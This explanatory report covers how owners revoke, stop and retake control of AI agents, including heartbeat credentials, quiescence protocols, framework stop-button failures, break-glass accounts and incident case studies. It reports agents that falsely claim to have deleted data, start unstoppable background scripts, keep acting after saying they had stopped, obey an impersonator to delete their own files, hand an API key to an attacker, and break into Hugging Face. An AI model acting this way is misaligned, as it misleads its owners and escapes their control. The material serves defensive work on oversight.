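When an owner withdraws several delegations at once, software that tests each withdrawal separately against the original graph can miss agents that should stop. For example, if the owner withdraws both arrows into the summary agent, that agent and the translation agent should stop. But each test finds a route through the other arrow, so the software stops neither agent. In the researchers' tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

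Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They selected 320 withdrawals in which the affected agent had another valid grant. VERA kept the agent working in all 320 cases, while a tree cascade wrongly stopped it every time. In all 880 cases where the effects should have crossed into another organisation, cascades that covered only one organisation's agents left some agents running that should have stopped.

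These results mostly follow from the rules being compared, so they confirm that VERA does what it should but don't show how common the problem is. The code of 28 public LangGraph applications provides better evidence of how common it is. Of the 47 graphs extracted from that code, 31 had a component with more than one parent. However, those graphs show how the programs pass control between components, and passing control doesn't always delegate authority.

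VERA is suitable only when one valid grant is enough. It is unsuitable for a payment that needs approval from two managers, where losing either approval should stop the agent. It is also unsuitable if the owner distrusts the summary agent itself because its software is compromised or its key has leaked. The owner should then revoke the agent's identity and all its grants.

The researchers leave the delivery of revocations to other systems. They suggest estimating the number of calls that still succeed after a revocation as the agent's call rate times the sum of token lifetime and propagation time. An agent that makes ten calls a minute with a 15-minute token could make 160 such calls if the revocation takes a minute to propagate. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that even a prompt and exact revocation can miss work that an agent has already handed on, such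 as a reservation.

### Credentials that need a sign of life

The methods so far require news of the revocation to reach someone, or a token to run out. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, reverses this by making a sub-agent's credential work only while its parent keeps sending signs of life, called heartbeats:

1. The parent's software signs a heartbeat every ten seconds. It contains the number of the current ten-second period.
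2. The sub-agent receives the heartbeat. When it makes a call, it signs a random number from the service together with the latest heartbeat.
3. The service checks both signatures, that the credential belongs to this parent, and that the heartbeat is recent enough. It needs only the parent's public key and a clock.
4. To stop the sub-agents, the owner stops the parent's heartbeats. The last one soon becomes too old, and services refuse the sub-agents' calls.

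The longest time a sub-agent can keep working is:

```
W ≤ freshness window + heartbeat interval + clock error
  = 30 s + 10 s + clock error
```

The extra interval comes from counting in whole periods. A heartbeat from period 0 is still acceptable in period 3, which ends 40 seconds after period 0 began. If the service's clock is a second slow, the limit is 41 seconds.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth (3,600 seconds ÷ 40 seconds), but the comparison is with a one-hour token that nobody can revoke early, which is a weak baseline. Compared with a five-minute credential, which the paper also lists, the improvement is 7.5-fold (300 seconds ÷ 40 seconds). Introspection without caching can be faster than a heartbeat as long as the network works. The stronger argument for heartbeats is that the 40-second limit still holds when the service can't reach the authorization server.

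In the largest test of a whole hierarchy, a root agent had 48 agents below it on three levels. After Deochake stopped the root, services were refusing all 48 within 16.0 seconds, under the 20-second limit for that test's settings. In a smaller stress test, a grandchild agent lasted 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated limit of 8. The paper counts this as a pass, and the excess may come from how the test measured time.

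In another test, five agents running GPT-4o-mini with heartbeats made 48 more tool calls in the 11.9-second window after their parent stopped, then none. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in about 45 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. Heartbeats helped, but a window of 11.9 seconds can still be too long, since the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

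A thief who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats forever, including after the owner shuts the parent down. The owner then has to tell every service over the network to stop trusting that key, which heartbeats were meant to make unnecessary. Deochake recommends keeping the key in an enclave to prevent theft.

The mechanism for stopping a single sub-agent also looks weaker than the paper suggests. The parent is supposed to stop sending that sub-agent heartbeats. But a heartbeat doesn't identify its recipient, so the excluded sub-agent could use a sibling's copy.

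Like attestation, a heartbeat doesn't show that the parent is behaving well. Heartbeats could resume automatically after a crash even if the agent has lost its history. A memoryless agent's heartbeats should come from software that the owner controls and that stops signing them when a session fails to load that history.

Services would have to add the heartbeat check, so for now the method suits an organisation that runs both the agents and the services. Deochake suggests giving the underlying token a long life, such as 24 hours, since the heartbeat limits access. Any service that didn't check the heartbeat would then accept the token for the full 24 hours.

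### Choosing what fails in an outage

With every method, a service that can't get an answer because a connection is broken must either refuse the call (fail closed) or accept it (fail open). Deochake says introspection fails open. Richer's standard doesn't specify what a service should do if the authorization server is unreachable, so whoever runs the service has to choose.

| Method | Revoked agent, normally | Revoked agent, authorization server unreachable | Legitimate agent, authorization server unreachable |
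|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour signed token | Up to 60 minutes | Up to 60 minutes | Works until the token expires |
| Five-minute signed token | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | Stops within 5 minutes |
| Uncached online check, fails closed | Stops almost at once | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| Uncached online check, fails open | Stops almost at once | Works until the token expires or the server returns | Works until the token expires |
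| Long token with pushed events | Seconds to about 15 minutes at Microsoft | Up to 28 hours at Microsoft | Usually keeps working |
| Heartbeats with a 30-second window | Up to 40 seconds | Up to 40 seconds | Keeps working while heartbeats arrive |

Agents that rely on heartbeats can keep working when the authorization server is down, but if their parent's heartbeats stop getting through, the whole group freezes after about 40 seconds. Occasional losses are much less disruptive. When Deochake simulated a network that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Real outages tend to lose many messages in a row, which disrupts agents more. Handing out heartbeats in advance helps legitimate agents keep working through an outage, but revoked agents can use them too.

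*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* favours online checks, on the grounds that networks are now available nearly everywhere and the extra delay is usually acceptable. That is reasonable for a company's internal services but less convincing for agents that work across several companies, where one provider's outage could stop everyone's work.

Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways to compare simplified versions of ten revocation methods when some gateways didn't receive revocation updates. With 20% of updates suppressed, online checks that failed closed also blocked 20% of legitimate work. Only two methods met all the researchers' targets, though different targets could have favored other methods. One regularly read a signed log, and the other pushed events to gateways and separately repaired missed deliveries. The repair method let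 through 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for the log. At 50% suppression it still let through only 1.7, but it exceeded the researchers' message limit. Heartbeats missed the targets because they used too many messages and left no record of the revocation.

An organisation can use different methods for different actions. Reading a calendar is low-risk enough for a token that lasts five to 15 minutes, which lets the agent keep reading it through a short outage. Deleting a database or sending money justifies an online check that fails closed, because a delayed payment is usually easier to repair than a wrong one. If all the agent's calls go through a broker, the broker can apply these different methods even for services that support neither introspection nor events, but all the work stops when the broker is down.

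## Checking that the withdrawn authority has no remaining effect

Suppose an agent runs a shop's newsletter. At 07:00 it asks the mail service to send 5,000 customers a discount offer at 09:00. The mail service checks the agent's token and queues the job. At 07:02 the owner sees that the discount is 90% instead of 9% and revokes the token, and by 07:15 every server refuses it. The offer still goes out at 09:00, because the program that sends queued mail doesn't check tokens.

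Revoking the token stopped the agent from submitting another job. But the mail service had checked the agent's authority only once, at 07:00, so the revocation did not affect work that had already passed that check.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, reproduced this gap in widely used software by holding a request just after its check, withdrawing the permission or emptying the queue, and then releasing the request. In Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, new requests failed after the withdrawal, but the held request still saved its data in all 30 trials. In NATS, which passes messages between programs, the counters read zero after the queue was empty, but a program that had already received a message still published its result in all 30 trials.

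In Kafka, which stores streams of messages, a request could still write its record even after every server had applied the withdrawal. Santos-Grueiro prevented this by blocking new requests under the old permission and waiting for earlier ones to finish. Late writes occurred in all 10 trials without this fix and in none with it, though the full version of the fix cut throughput by 15% to 19% in the test setup.

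These tests deliberately delayed requests, so they show that late effects are possible but not how common they are. The gap between a check and a write is usually short, but a queue like the newsletter's can extend it to hours or months.

### What can outlive a revocation

| What remains | How it can act later | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Derived credentials | A sub-agent keeps using a token it got through the revoked one | The authorization server's records |
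| Queued and scheduled jobs | A program runs the job without checking who asked for it | The service's queue and the computer's scheduler |
| Webhooks | One service keeps calling another whenever a chosen event happens | The settings of each service |
| Reservations | A held room or payment turns into a charge | The provider's booking records |
| Open sessions | A signed-in browser or database connection stays open | The service's list of active sessions |
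| New accounts and keys | The agent created a second key or invited another user | The service's audit log |

The newsletter's owner could have found the mailing in the mail service's list of scheduled messages and cancelled it there.

Ordinary requests can leave background processes running. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents. One researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check into a file and watch whether the file went stale. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that setup was complete. Scripts like these can keep running after the owner has cut the agent off from its model.

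Stopping an agent can also trigger new activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The owner has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If a service must keep running, a trusted replacement should take over first. The paper's design keeps a record of all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they rely on.

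South recommends removing a permanently retired agent's identifier from every access list. Someone should also take over or shut down whatever the agent owns.

### Closing one grant across several services

In September 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed a way to check all of this for one grant, in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. They call the goal root-scoped quiescence. The root is a principal's original grant, and quiescence means that nothing can use the withdrawn grant to cause a new effect. Their protocol has four main parts:

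1. Close the old grant. A central ledger retires it, so that nobody can use it to issue tokens or start sub-agents. The ledger also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under the grant.
2. Put a barrier at each service that can act. The service then refuses any action that relies on the retired grant, and writes a receipt for each action it had accepted before the barrier went up.
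3. Account for messages in transit. Each message has its own identifier, and the records must show that a service accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
4. Preserve work with separate authority. If another current grant independently permits a job, the job can switch to that grant in one recorded step, but it can't do more than before.

Each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports.

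The barrier has to be at the last point where the service can still refuse. For the newsletter, that is the program that sends the mail, not the one that accepts jobs. The third part is necessary because two services can both correctly report an empty queue while a message is in transit between them.

### Two principals and one worker

Zhu and Wang's main example has two principals, A and B, who share a remote worker, a program that carries out jobs for agents. Under A's grant, a message has been queued and a reservation made with a provider. A then shuts down the agent. The cancellation succeeds, the authorization server revokes the token, and the agent's process exits. But the worker can still read the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

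Deleting the worker would prevent the purchase but also stop B's work, while leaving it alone would let it keep using A's authority.

Suppose the reservation is for a conference hall. Under the protocol, the ledger retires A's grant and lists the queued message as unfinished. The booking service sets its barrier. When the worker reads the message and tries to confirm the hall, the booking service refuses, and the worker records the job as ended. After the booking service also closes the reservation, the verifier can report that A's grant has stopped. B's jobs continue throughout.

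If B had independently approved the same booking, the worker could switch the job to B's grant and finish it. If the booking needed approval from both principals, losing A's approval would stop the job. These two cases are distinguishable because the protocol records which combination of grants each job relies on.

The booking service may have confirmed the hall before its barrier was in place. The protocol records that confirmation but doesn't undo it, so A still has to cancel the booking and may have to pay for it.

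### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang built a suite of 17 test cases, and all 17 gave the expected outcome. The most informative ones took the same scheduled action and changed only the way of stopping it:

| Attempt to stop the action | Result |
|---|---|
| The worker acknowledged a cancellation | The action went through in 2 of 2 cases |
| The ledger retired the grant, but there was no barrier | The action went through in 1 of 1 |
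| The ledger retired the grant and there was a barrier | The barrier blocked the action in 2 of 2 |

The barrier also held after a restart and against a program that had opened the ledger before the shutdown. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. The researchers then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways and recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally expose tampering. The checker rejected all 44.

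These results come from running the protocol in a test suite built by its designers, with a local worker, harmless test records and no deployed service. They show that the rules work in code, but not that any bank or booking site offers the barriers and receipts the rules require. Even where a service has a suitable control, an agent's tool may not expose it. Santos-Grueiro traced one control through each of 20 operations and found that the tool version had dropped, weakened or moved it in nine.

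Zhu and Wang also prove that the verifier never wrongly reports a stop if their assumptions hold. One assumption is that the list of services is complete, so the proof doesn't cover an account that the agent opened and nobody recorded.

### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot tell

The verifier gives one of three answers. "Stopped" means that every service on the list has its barrier in place and the records account for every job and message. "Not stopped" means that the evidence shows something that can still act, or an action that got past a barrier. "Cannot tell" means that evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

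A timeout must not be treated as proof that work has stopped. If the booking service hasn't answered for an hour, it may have no work left, or it may have a job scheduled for next Tuesday. Waiting another hour won't show which is true. Elapsed time is evidence only when the service enforces a deadline at the moment it acts. For example, the 09:00 mailing can still go out after the newsletter agent's token expires, because the mail service no longer checks the token.

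Under this rule, an owner may never get a "stopped" answer if a service never responds and can't block old work. The owner can limit the damage in other ways, such as cancelling the payment card, but the record should still read "cannot tell".

Liu and colleagues found that a receiver could store a revocation without its gateways enforcing it. They built a monitor that reports a revocation as "complete", "partial", "indeterminate" or "violated", and a later confirmation can't erase a violation. They compared the monitor with two simpler rules in eight cases. The first rule declared the revocation complete once the receiver had stored it, and was wrong in seven cases. The second waited for the gateways to confirm, and was wrong in five. The monitor made no false declarations, because it also checked, independently of the gateways' reports, whether the revoked authority still had any effect.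 The researchers designed the cases around faults, so these are not everyday error rates.

The researchers also revoked an agent's permission partway through ten file and database tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, attempted each task twice in each condition. When all the gateways enforced the revocation, they refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When some gateways didn't enforce it, the agent made 344 calls after the revocation, which caused 145 changes to files or databases. The researchers counted the changes from the files and the database's log.

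### When a stop button doesn't stop

Zhu and Wang cite *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which tested the stop controls in six frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The basic tests used small workflows with no language model, so any action after a stop was caused by the framework.

All six frameworks had at least one setup in which the framework confirmed a cancellation and the action happened anyway. In the five Python frameworks, this occurred when a tool ran on a separate thread, which the cancellation didn't interrupt. Tools that Python could interrupt stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them.

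Timeout behavior varied more. In some setups, the action went through after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI ran past the deadline, finished the action and only then reported the timeout. The OpenAI SDK didn't allow a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which is inconvenient for developers but avoids giving them the false impression that the timeout would stop the action.

In the five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, the pause for approval also did not stop every action. If an agent requested two actions in the same step and one needed approval, the other could go ahead during the pause. Khan ran four models 300 times each on tasks likely to cause this, and in 215 of the 1,200 runs an action took place before the person had decided. On ordinary customer-service tasks, models mostly made changes one at a time, so the problem is probably much rarer in normal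 use.

Khan also collected 13 public reports of stop controls failing. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user cancelled it or it timed out.

Khan's remedy is to route every action through an external gate, much like a broker. The gate holds actions during an approval pause and refuses those from cancelled runs. When Khan routed the same 1,200 runs through it, no action went ahead early. The gate can't block actions that bypass it or undo those that have already happened.

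Moon Lee's note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) covers decommissioning, which means retiring an agent permanently. According to Zhu and Wang, Lee's method sorts the evidence into authority, execution, commitments and operational state, then checks it against a written specification. The method can reveal missing evidence, but somebody still has to stop the work and collect the evidence.

*AI Debris* (2026) warns that decommissioning can become "paper compliance", which looks strong in the documents but achieves little. An example would be an administrator ticking "all jobs stopped" because the framework displayed "run cancelled".

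### Copies that survive deletion

Copies of passwords and private messages may remain after all the work has stopped. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner gave the agent a made-up password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email. It eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, asked for confirmation and went ahead.

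The agent then reported that the secret was gone. But the reset had deleted only the email setup on the agent's machine. When the owner looked at the mailbox on proton.me, the provider's website, the email was still there. The agent had lost access to its mail, and the owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

The same agent had also named six researchers in a public post without their consent. When one of them objected, it removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory file and daily logs, and said "the record is gone". Another researcher then noticed that the agent could still identify the person who had complained, because the session's context contained the full conversation.

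The agent had offered to prove the deletion with a "diff", a comparison of the old and new versions of the file. A diff shows removed lines, so the names had probably also survived in the file's version history.

The study was designed to find weaknesses and didn't measure how often agents make false reports of this kind. The agent ran on Kimi K2.5 with an early version of OpenClaw, and newer models may describe their deletions more accurately. But even a more accurate model has no access to a provider's backups or the context of another session. An agent's report that it has erased something is therefore not evidence of erasure, although it can suggest places to check.

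*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists other places where unwanted material can survive, including summaries, search indexes, cached plans and files shared with other agents. It recommends isolating the material and recording where each copy came from before deleting anything, since a hasty cleanup can destroy evidence of what happened. For a leaked key, the owner can record the key's fingerprint and the location of each copy without keeping the key itself.

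Searching for the exact text also misses paraphrases. If a summary gives the alarm code as "the year the shop opened", a search for the four digits won't find it.

### A closing checklist

Someone with direct access to the services should do these checks without going through the agent. They should record "cannot tell" for any check where the evidence isn't available.

| What to confirm | Outside evidence that settles it |
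|---|---|
| The old credential no longer works | Each service refuses a harmless call made with it, while the same call with a valid credential succeeds |
| No derived credential still works | The authorization server's records account for every token issued under the grant, and the services refuse those tokens |
| No job is waiting or running | The queue and scheduler show how every job ended, and the computer's process list shows no leftover scripts |
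| No webhook remains | Each service's settings, opened from the owner's account, list none that the agent created |
| No reservation can become a charge | The provider's records show each one as cancelled or completed, and the payment company shows no open holds |
| No session is still open | The service's list of active sessions contains none belonging to the agent |
| The agent left no new accounts or keys | The audit logs for the whole life of the grant show every key created and user invited, and an administrator has dealt with each |
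| Nothing has happened since the barriers went up | Sent mail, database logs and bank statements show no later action under the old grant |
| Work under other grants continues | The services' logs show recent successful calls under those grants |
| Each known copy of deleted data is gone | The owner's own search of the provider's storage, version history and backups finds nothing, and the provider confirms deletion of copies the owner can't search |

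## Taking back control in an emergency

Working through a closing checklist can take days, but in an emergency the owner may have only minutes and may not yet know what has gone wrong. An impostor can exploit that hurry, so a quick way of taking over an agent is safe only if strangers can't use it.

### Who can give the order

Shapira and colleagues tried impersonating Chris, the owner of one of their OpenClaw agents, Ash. Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for private information about other users, and Ash refused and told the researcher to ask Chris. The researcher then changed their display name on Discord, a chat service, to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the researcher's account still had the same ID, which is fixed for every Discord account.

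The researcher next opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation, so it relied on the display name and the tone of the messages, and accepted the researcher as its owner. It began preparing to shut down. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, persona and tool settings. The researcher also renamed the agent and reassigned administrative access to it.

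Ash had spotted the impostor once, but had no memory of this when a new conversation began. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed Discord ID in the agent's standing instructions. Checking that ID would have exposed the false Chris, but the check only works on Discord and fails if a thief takes over Chris's real account. They conclude that agents need cryptographic or multi-factor proof of identity, such as a password plus a physical device for the latter.

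In a later test, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash about an invented emergency and asked it to warn everyone, and Ash emailed a made-up accusation to its whole contact list. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for personnel security* (2026) list the usual signs of a fraudulent payment request: threatening demands for immediate action, pressure for secrecy, and requests to skip normal procedures. A genuine order to stop an agent is also urgent, so urgency alone doesn't show that an order is false. But if the normal procedure takes only a minute, a real owner has little reason to skip it, so a request to skip it is a much better warning sign.

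A phone call alone isn't enough proof that a request is genuine. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Privileged User Access Security Standard* (2026) requires administrators who receive a request by message, phone or video to confirm it through a second channel that they can verify cryptographically before acting on it. Because of AI-generated deepfakes, they must not rely on a voice or face alone. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on identity and access (2026) rules out email as the second channel.

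An order to stop the calendar agent could work like this:

1. The owner signs in to the broker's administration page with a security key, a small device that signs a challenge without revealing its private key.
2. The page shows the exact order, such as "suspend calendar-agent in all sessions".
3. The owner confirms it with the security key. If the order is hard to undo, such as deleting files or handing an account to someone else, a second person must confirm it too.
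4. The broker refuses the agent's next call and records who gave the order.

One person should be able to pause an agent without anyone else's approval, because the owner can reverse a pause. To keep it reversible, a pause should not change the agent's files. If the person impersonating Chris had only been able to pause Ash, the real Chris could have restarted it.

### Stopping an agent without its consent

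The order goes to the broker rather than the agent, because the broker can cut off access without the agent's agreement, and an agent that agrees to stop may still keep going. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept answering whenever someone new wrote to it. It had no way to block messages or stop its own processing. If a short wait is safe, the owner can first ask the agent to save its work, but the stop should go ahead whatever the agent replies.

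AI companies have started to build systems that can stop a model's actions without a person's order. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's system is faster. It watches for models that try to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

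Thirty minutes is soon enough to limit a slow theft of computing time, but not to stop a deletion as quick as the one at PocketOS. Blocking a call before it runs can prevent that kind of damage if the system identifies the call as dangerous. Blocking will also sometimes stop legitimate tasks, which are easier to recover if the system pauses the agent without deleting anything.

### Break-glass access

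Sometimes administrators can't sign in to revoke an agent's credentials. The company's sign-in service may be down or misconfigured, or an agent with administrator rights may have removed its supervisors' access. Break-glass access is a sealed, closely logged emergency route to administrative control for these cases. The Australian Signals Directorate allows its use only when normal sign-in doesn't work. If an agent's key has leaked but the administrators can still sign in, they should revoke the key in the usual way.

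Microsoft's guidance for Entra recommends at least two emergency accounts that don't depend on any other sign-in system. Each should use a passkey or a certificate, and the method should differ from the one administrators use every day. Otherwise, if administrators approve sign-ins on a phone, a phone network failure would lock them out of the emergency accounts too. The organisation should keep the credentials in fireproof safes in separate places and use the accounts only from a designated secure computer.

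Microsoft recommends an alert whenever somebody signs in to one of these accounts. It also recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after staff changes. In the drill, authorised people sign in, carry out an administrative task and check that the alert goes off. They need to sign in because the account may no longer work, even if its security key is still in the safe.

Routine security rules can disable an emergency account between drills. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to disable administrator access after 45 days without use, and the Department for Work and Pensions suspends dormant administrator accounts after four weeks. An organisation that applied either rule to every account and held drills every 90 days could find its emergency account disabled in an emergency. It should exempt the account or test it more often. Microsoft says these accounts must be exempt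 from automatic cleanup.

#### Two people, but not always the same two

The Department for Work and Pensions requires at least two people for the most security-critical administrator actions. One can enable the operation while the other carries it out, or each can enter part of a passphrase. For a break-glass account, one person could open the safe that holds the security key while another supplies its PIN.

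Requiring two people makes abuse harder but raises the chance that nobody can respond. Suppose, for illustration, that each administrator is unreachable 10% of the time. If there are only two holders and both must take part, the release fails 19% of the time. If any two of four can do it, it fails only about 0.4% of the time, as long as they aren't all away for the same reason. Secret sharing can divide a safe's combination so that any two of the four holders can reconstruct it.

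#### After use

Anyone who uses an emergency account sees its credentials, so the Australian Signals Directorate says the account's custodian should change them afterwards and test the new ones. Someone also has to record who used the account, why, and what they changed, because the account doesn't identify an individual and the system may not have logged everything. Microsoft recommends reviewing every use to establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse.

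### Keeping the agent away from the emergency route

OpenClaw agents can edit their own standing instructions, and Shapira and colleagues gave theirs unrestricted access to the command line, in some cases with administrator rights. If a file on such a machine lists who can stop the agent, the agent can change that list, either on its own or because someone persuaded it to.

The Department for Work and Pensions sorts administrators into four tiers. Tier 0, the most powerful, can create other powerful accounts, while tier 3 can do limited jobs such as resetting an ordinary user's password. Technical controls must stop accounts in a less powerful tier from changing or resetting the credentials of accounts in a more powerful one. An agent that does administrative work should be in the least powerful tier that lets it do its job, and the people who can stop it should be in a more powerful one.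 That way, even if a hostile message takes over the agent, it can't change the spending cap, the alerts, the recovery email address or the list of people who can stop it.

An agent can cut off emergency access even when its instructions are reasonable. If a company asks it to remove unused accounts, an emergency account that has been idle for two months will look like one of them. The agent won't remember a warning from an earlier session to leave that account alone, so its permissions must not allow it to remove the account.

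People can also misuse the emergency accounts. Microsoft advises exempting these accounts from rules that could block a sign-in, such as one that rejects unfamiliar computers, because a faulty rule may have caused the emergency. But the exemption means those rules won't stop a thief who has the security key. The accounts also have the highest level of access, so a dishonest administrator could use one to switch off the alerts and delete the logs. The organisation should copy the logs to a system the accounts don't control and send the alerts to someone who can't open the safes.

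A separate broker account that can only pause agents could make break-glass access less necessary. The person on call could carry the account's security key. Anyone who stole the key could interrupt work but couldn't read data, move money or appoint new administrators.

### The order of action

For an agent that has leaked a key or begun behaving strangely, a sensible default order is:

1. **Cap spending.** Set the agent's limit at or near zero, at the provider or the broker. This takes one change and doesn't require anyone to know the cause.
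2. **Suspend the identity.** The authorization server and the broker then refuse new credentials to the agent in every session. Suspend its sub-agents too.
3. **Revoke the grants.** This deals with the tokens and keys that already exist. Start with the ones that can do the most harm.
4. **Isolate the machine.** Cut its network connections but leave it switched on. This also stops scripts and credentials that nobody knew about from reaching outside services.
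5. **Preserve evidence.** Copy the machine's working memory, its disk and the agent's transcript, and save the logs of the services it used. A new session can't say what the last one did, so investigators depend on these copies.
6. **Replace every secret the agent could reach**, whether or not anyone seems to have used it. Do this from a different computer.
7. **Rebuild.** Install the software again from a clean source and read the agent's files before restoring them.
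8. **Notify** the services and people affected, and tell them what to do, such as which tokens to replace.

Responders have to isolate the machine before replacing its secrets, or an intruder who is still there may read the new ones. They also have to copy the evidence before rebuilding the machine, because rebuilding destroys it. The copies contain credentials too, so investigators should store them as carefully as the originals and check what is in them before sending them to an outside company.

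Step 6 is much quicker with a good register. In September 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate added a requirement for organisations to keep a register of their AI agents. The register covers each agent's accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and data.

Step 7 takes longer with an agent than with most software because the agent's memory and instruction files shape what it does next. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to save a link to a set of rules the researcher could still edit. If the owner had rebuilt the machine and restored the memory file without reading it, Ash would have gone back to following those rules.

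When several people are available, they can do different steps at once. The agent's effects may continue after it is suspended, so people still have to run the closing checks afterward.

### When to change the order

| Situation | What to do first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is deleting data now | Lock the database or isolate the machine | A spending cap doesn't stop deletions |
| A thief is using a copied key elsewhere | Revoke the key | Isolating the agent's machine doesn't affect the thief |
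| A thief has a wallet's private key | Move the money to a new wallet | Nobody can revoke the key |
| Only the running agent has a key the owner needs | Recover the key, with spending blocked meanwhile | Ending the session may destroy the only copy |
| An intruder has several ways in | Prepare all the revocations, then make them together | An intruder who loses one may quickly use the others |
| People depend on the agent's service | Start a trusted replacement, unless the agent is doing worse harm | Stopping the service could hurt them |
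| Another company can stop the harm sooner | Call that company | Waiting until step 8 wastes time |

Shutting down the machine is a simple way to stop the agent, but it normally erases the working memory, which may hold evidence or the only copy of a key. The owner should still shut the machine down when the agent is destroying something valuable every second.

An owner who can't tell whether an alarm is real should pause the agent first and leave its grants in place. If the alarm is false, the owner then loses an hour's work. If the alarm concerns a stolen key, pausing the agent is not enough, because the thief can use the key without it.

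### METR's stolen key

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, describes a theft in March 2026 that went unnoticed for three weeks. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented computer that a fault had left open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the computer and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent gave. The attacker also added their own login key to the computer so they could get back in.

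An attacker used a stolen METR API key to run about $600,000 worth of computing on METR's account for publicly available models. That figure is the credits' commercial value rather than a direct loss, because the company that made the models had given METR the credits for free (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*).

Nobody noticed partly because the credits were free, so there was no growing bill. METR's evaluations also use huge amounts of text and often produce odd errors about usage limits, so its staff were used to them. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests the provider had refused for exceeding those limits. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on this kind of key.

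Over 21 days, the theft averaged:

```
$600,000 ÷ 21 days  ≈  $28,600 a day, or about $1,190 an hour
```

With a cap of $2,000 a day, the most the attacker could have used is:

```
$2,000 × 21 days  =  $42,000
```

That is 93% less, even if nobody had noticed for the full three weeks. At the average rate, the attacker would have hit the cap in about an hour and 40 minutes on the first day. If hitting the cap had also triggered an alert and somebody had acted on it that day, the loss would have been $2,000.

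A $2,000 cap on the whole account might have stopped METR's own evaluations, which can legitimately use a lot of computing. The cap would have been practical only on a separate key for that researcher's agents. Where the provider offers no cap, a broker can track the spending. A broker would also have kept the key from the agent, so the agent would have had no key to give away. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where it can, but an alert is weaker than a cap because somebody still has to read it and act.

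Honea (2026), in *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, wants every leaked credential to be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". The METR theft averaged about $20 a minute, but the sixty seconds begin only when somebody finds the leak, and nobody found this one for three weeks. The agent gave the key to the attacker in a conversation, so a program that searches public code for leaked keys would probably have missed it. METR needed an alarm for unusual use much more than faster revocation.

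### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Fortune (2026) attributes the attack to OpenAI's models and dates it to July 9–13. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it didn't yet know which model was responsible.

Both organisations covered most of the default sequence:

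| Step | METR, after the March theft | Hugging Face, after the July intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend and revoke | Withdrew all of the researcher's access | Revoked the affected credentials and tokens |
| Isolate | Stopped the rented computer | Removed the intruder from the affected groups of servers |
| Preserve evidence | Copied the computer's disk and the researcher's laptop | Analysed a log of more than 17,000 events |
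| Replace secrets | Replaced every credential on the computer | Replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution |
| Rebuild | Wiped the laptop | Rebuilt the compromised servers and closed the flaw that let the intruder in |
| Notify | Told the company that supplied the credits | Published a disclosure, told the police and advised users to replace their access tokens |

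METR withdrew all of the researcher's access even though the researcher had no access to sensitive material. That was reasonable, because restoring access later is easy and nobody yet knew how far the attacker had got. METR also had to stop the computer, because if it had replaced only the API key, the attacker could have logged in again with the extra login key and collected the new one. METR later investigated and found no compromise beyond the one API key. Its security consultant checked those findings and made its own assessment.

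METR located the compromised computer before revoking any access, and it doesn't say how long the search took. Disabling the stolen key first would have ended the theft sooner, but it might have interrupted other work that used the key.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a broader replacement of credentials than METR's account does. The company had a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, but it also began rotating other secrets that showed no sign of misuse. It improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The intruder had moved between servers over a weekend, so the old alarms may have been slow to reach anyone.

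Hugging Face used AI agents to work out from the log which credentials the intruder had touched, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own servers, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

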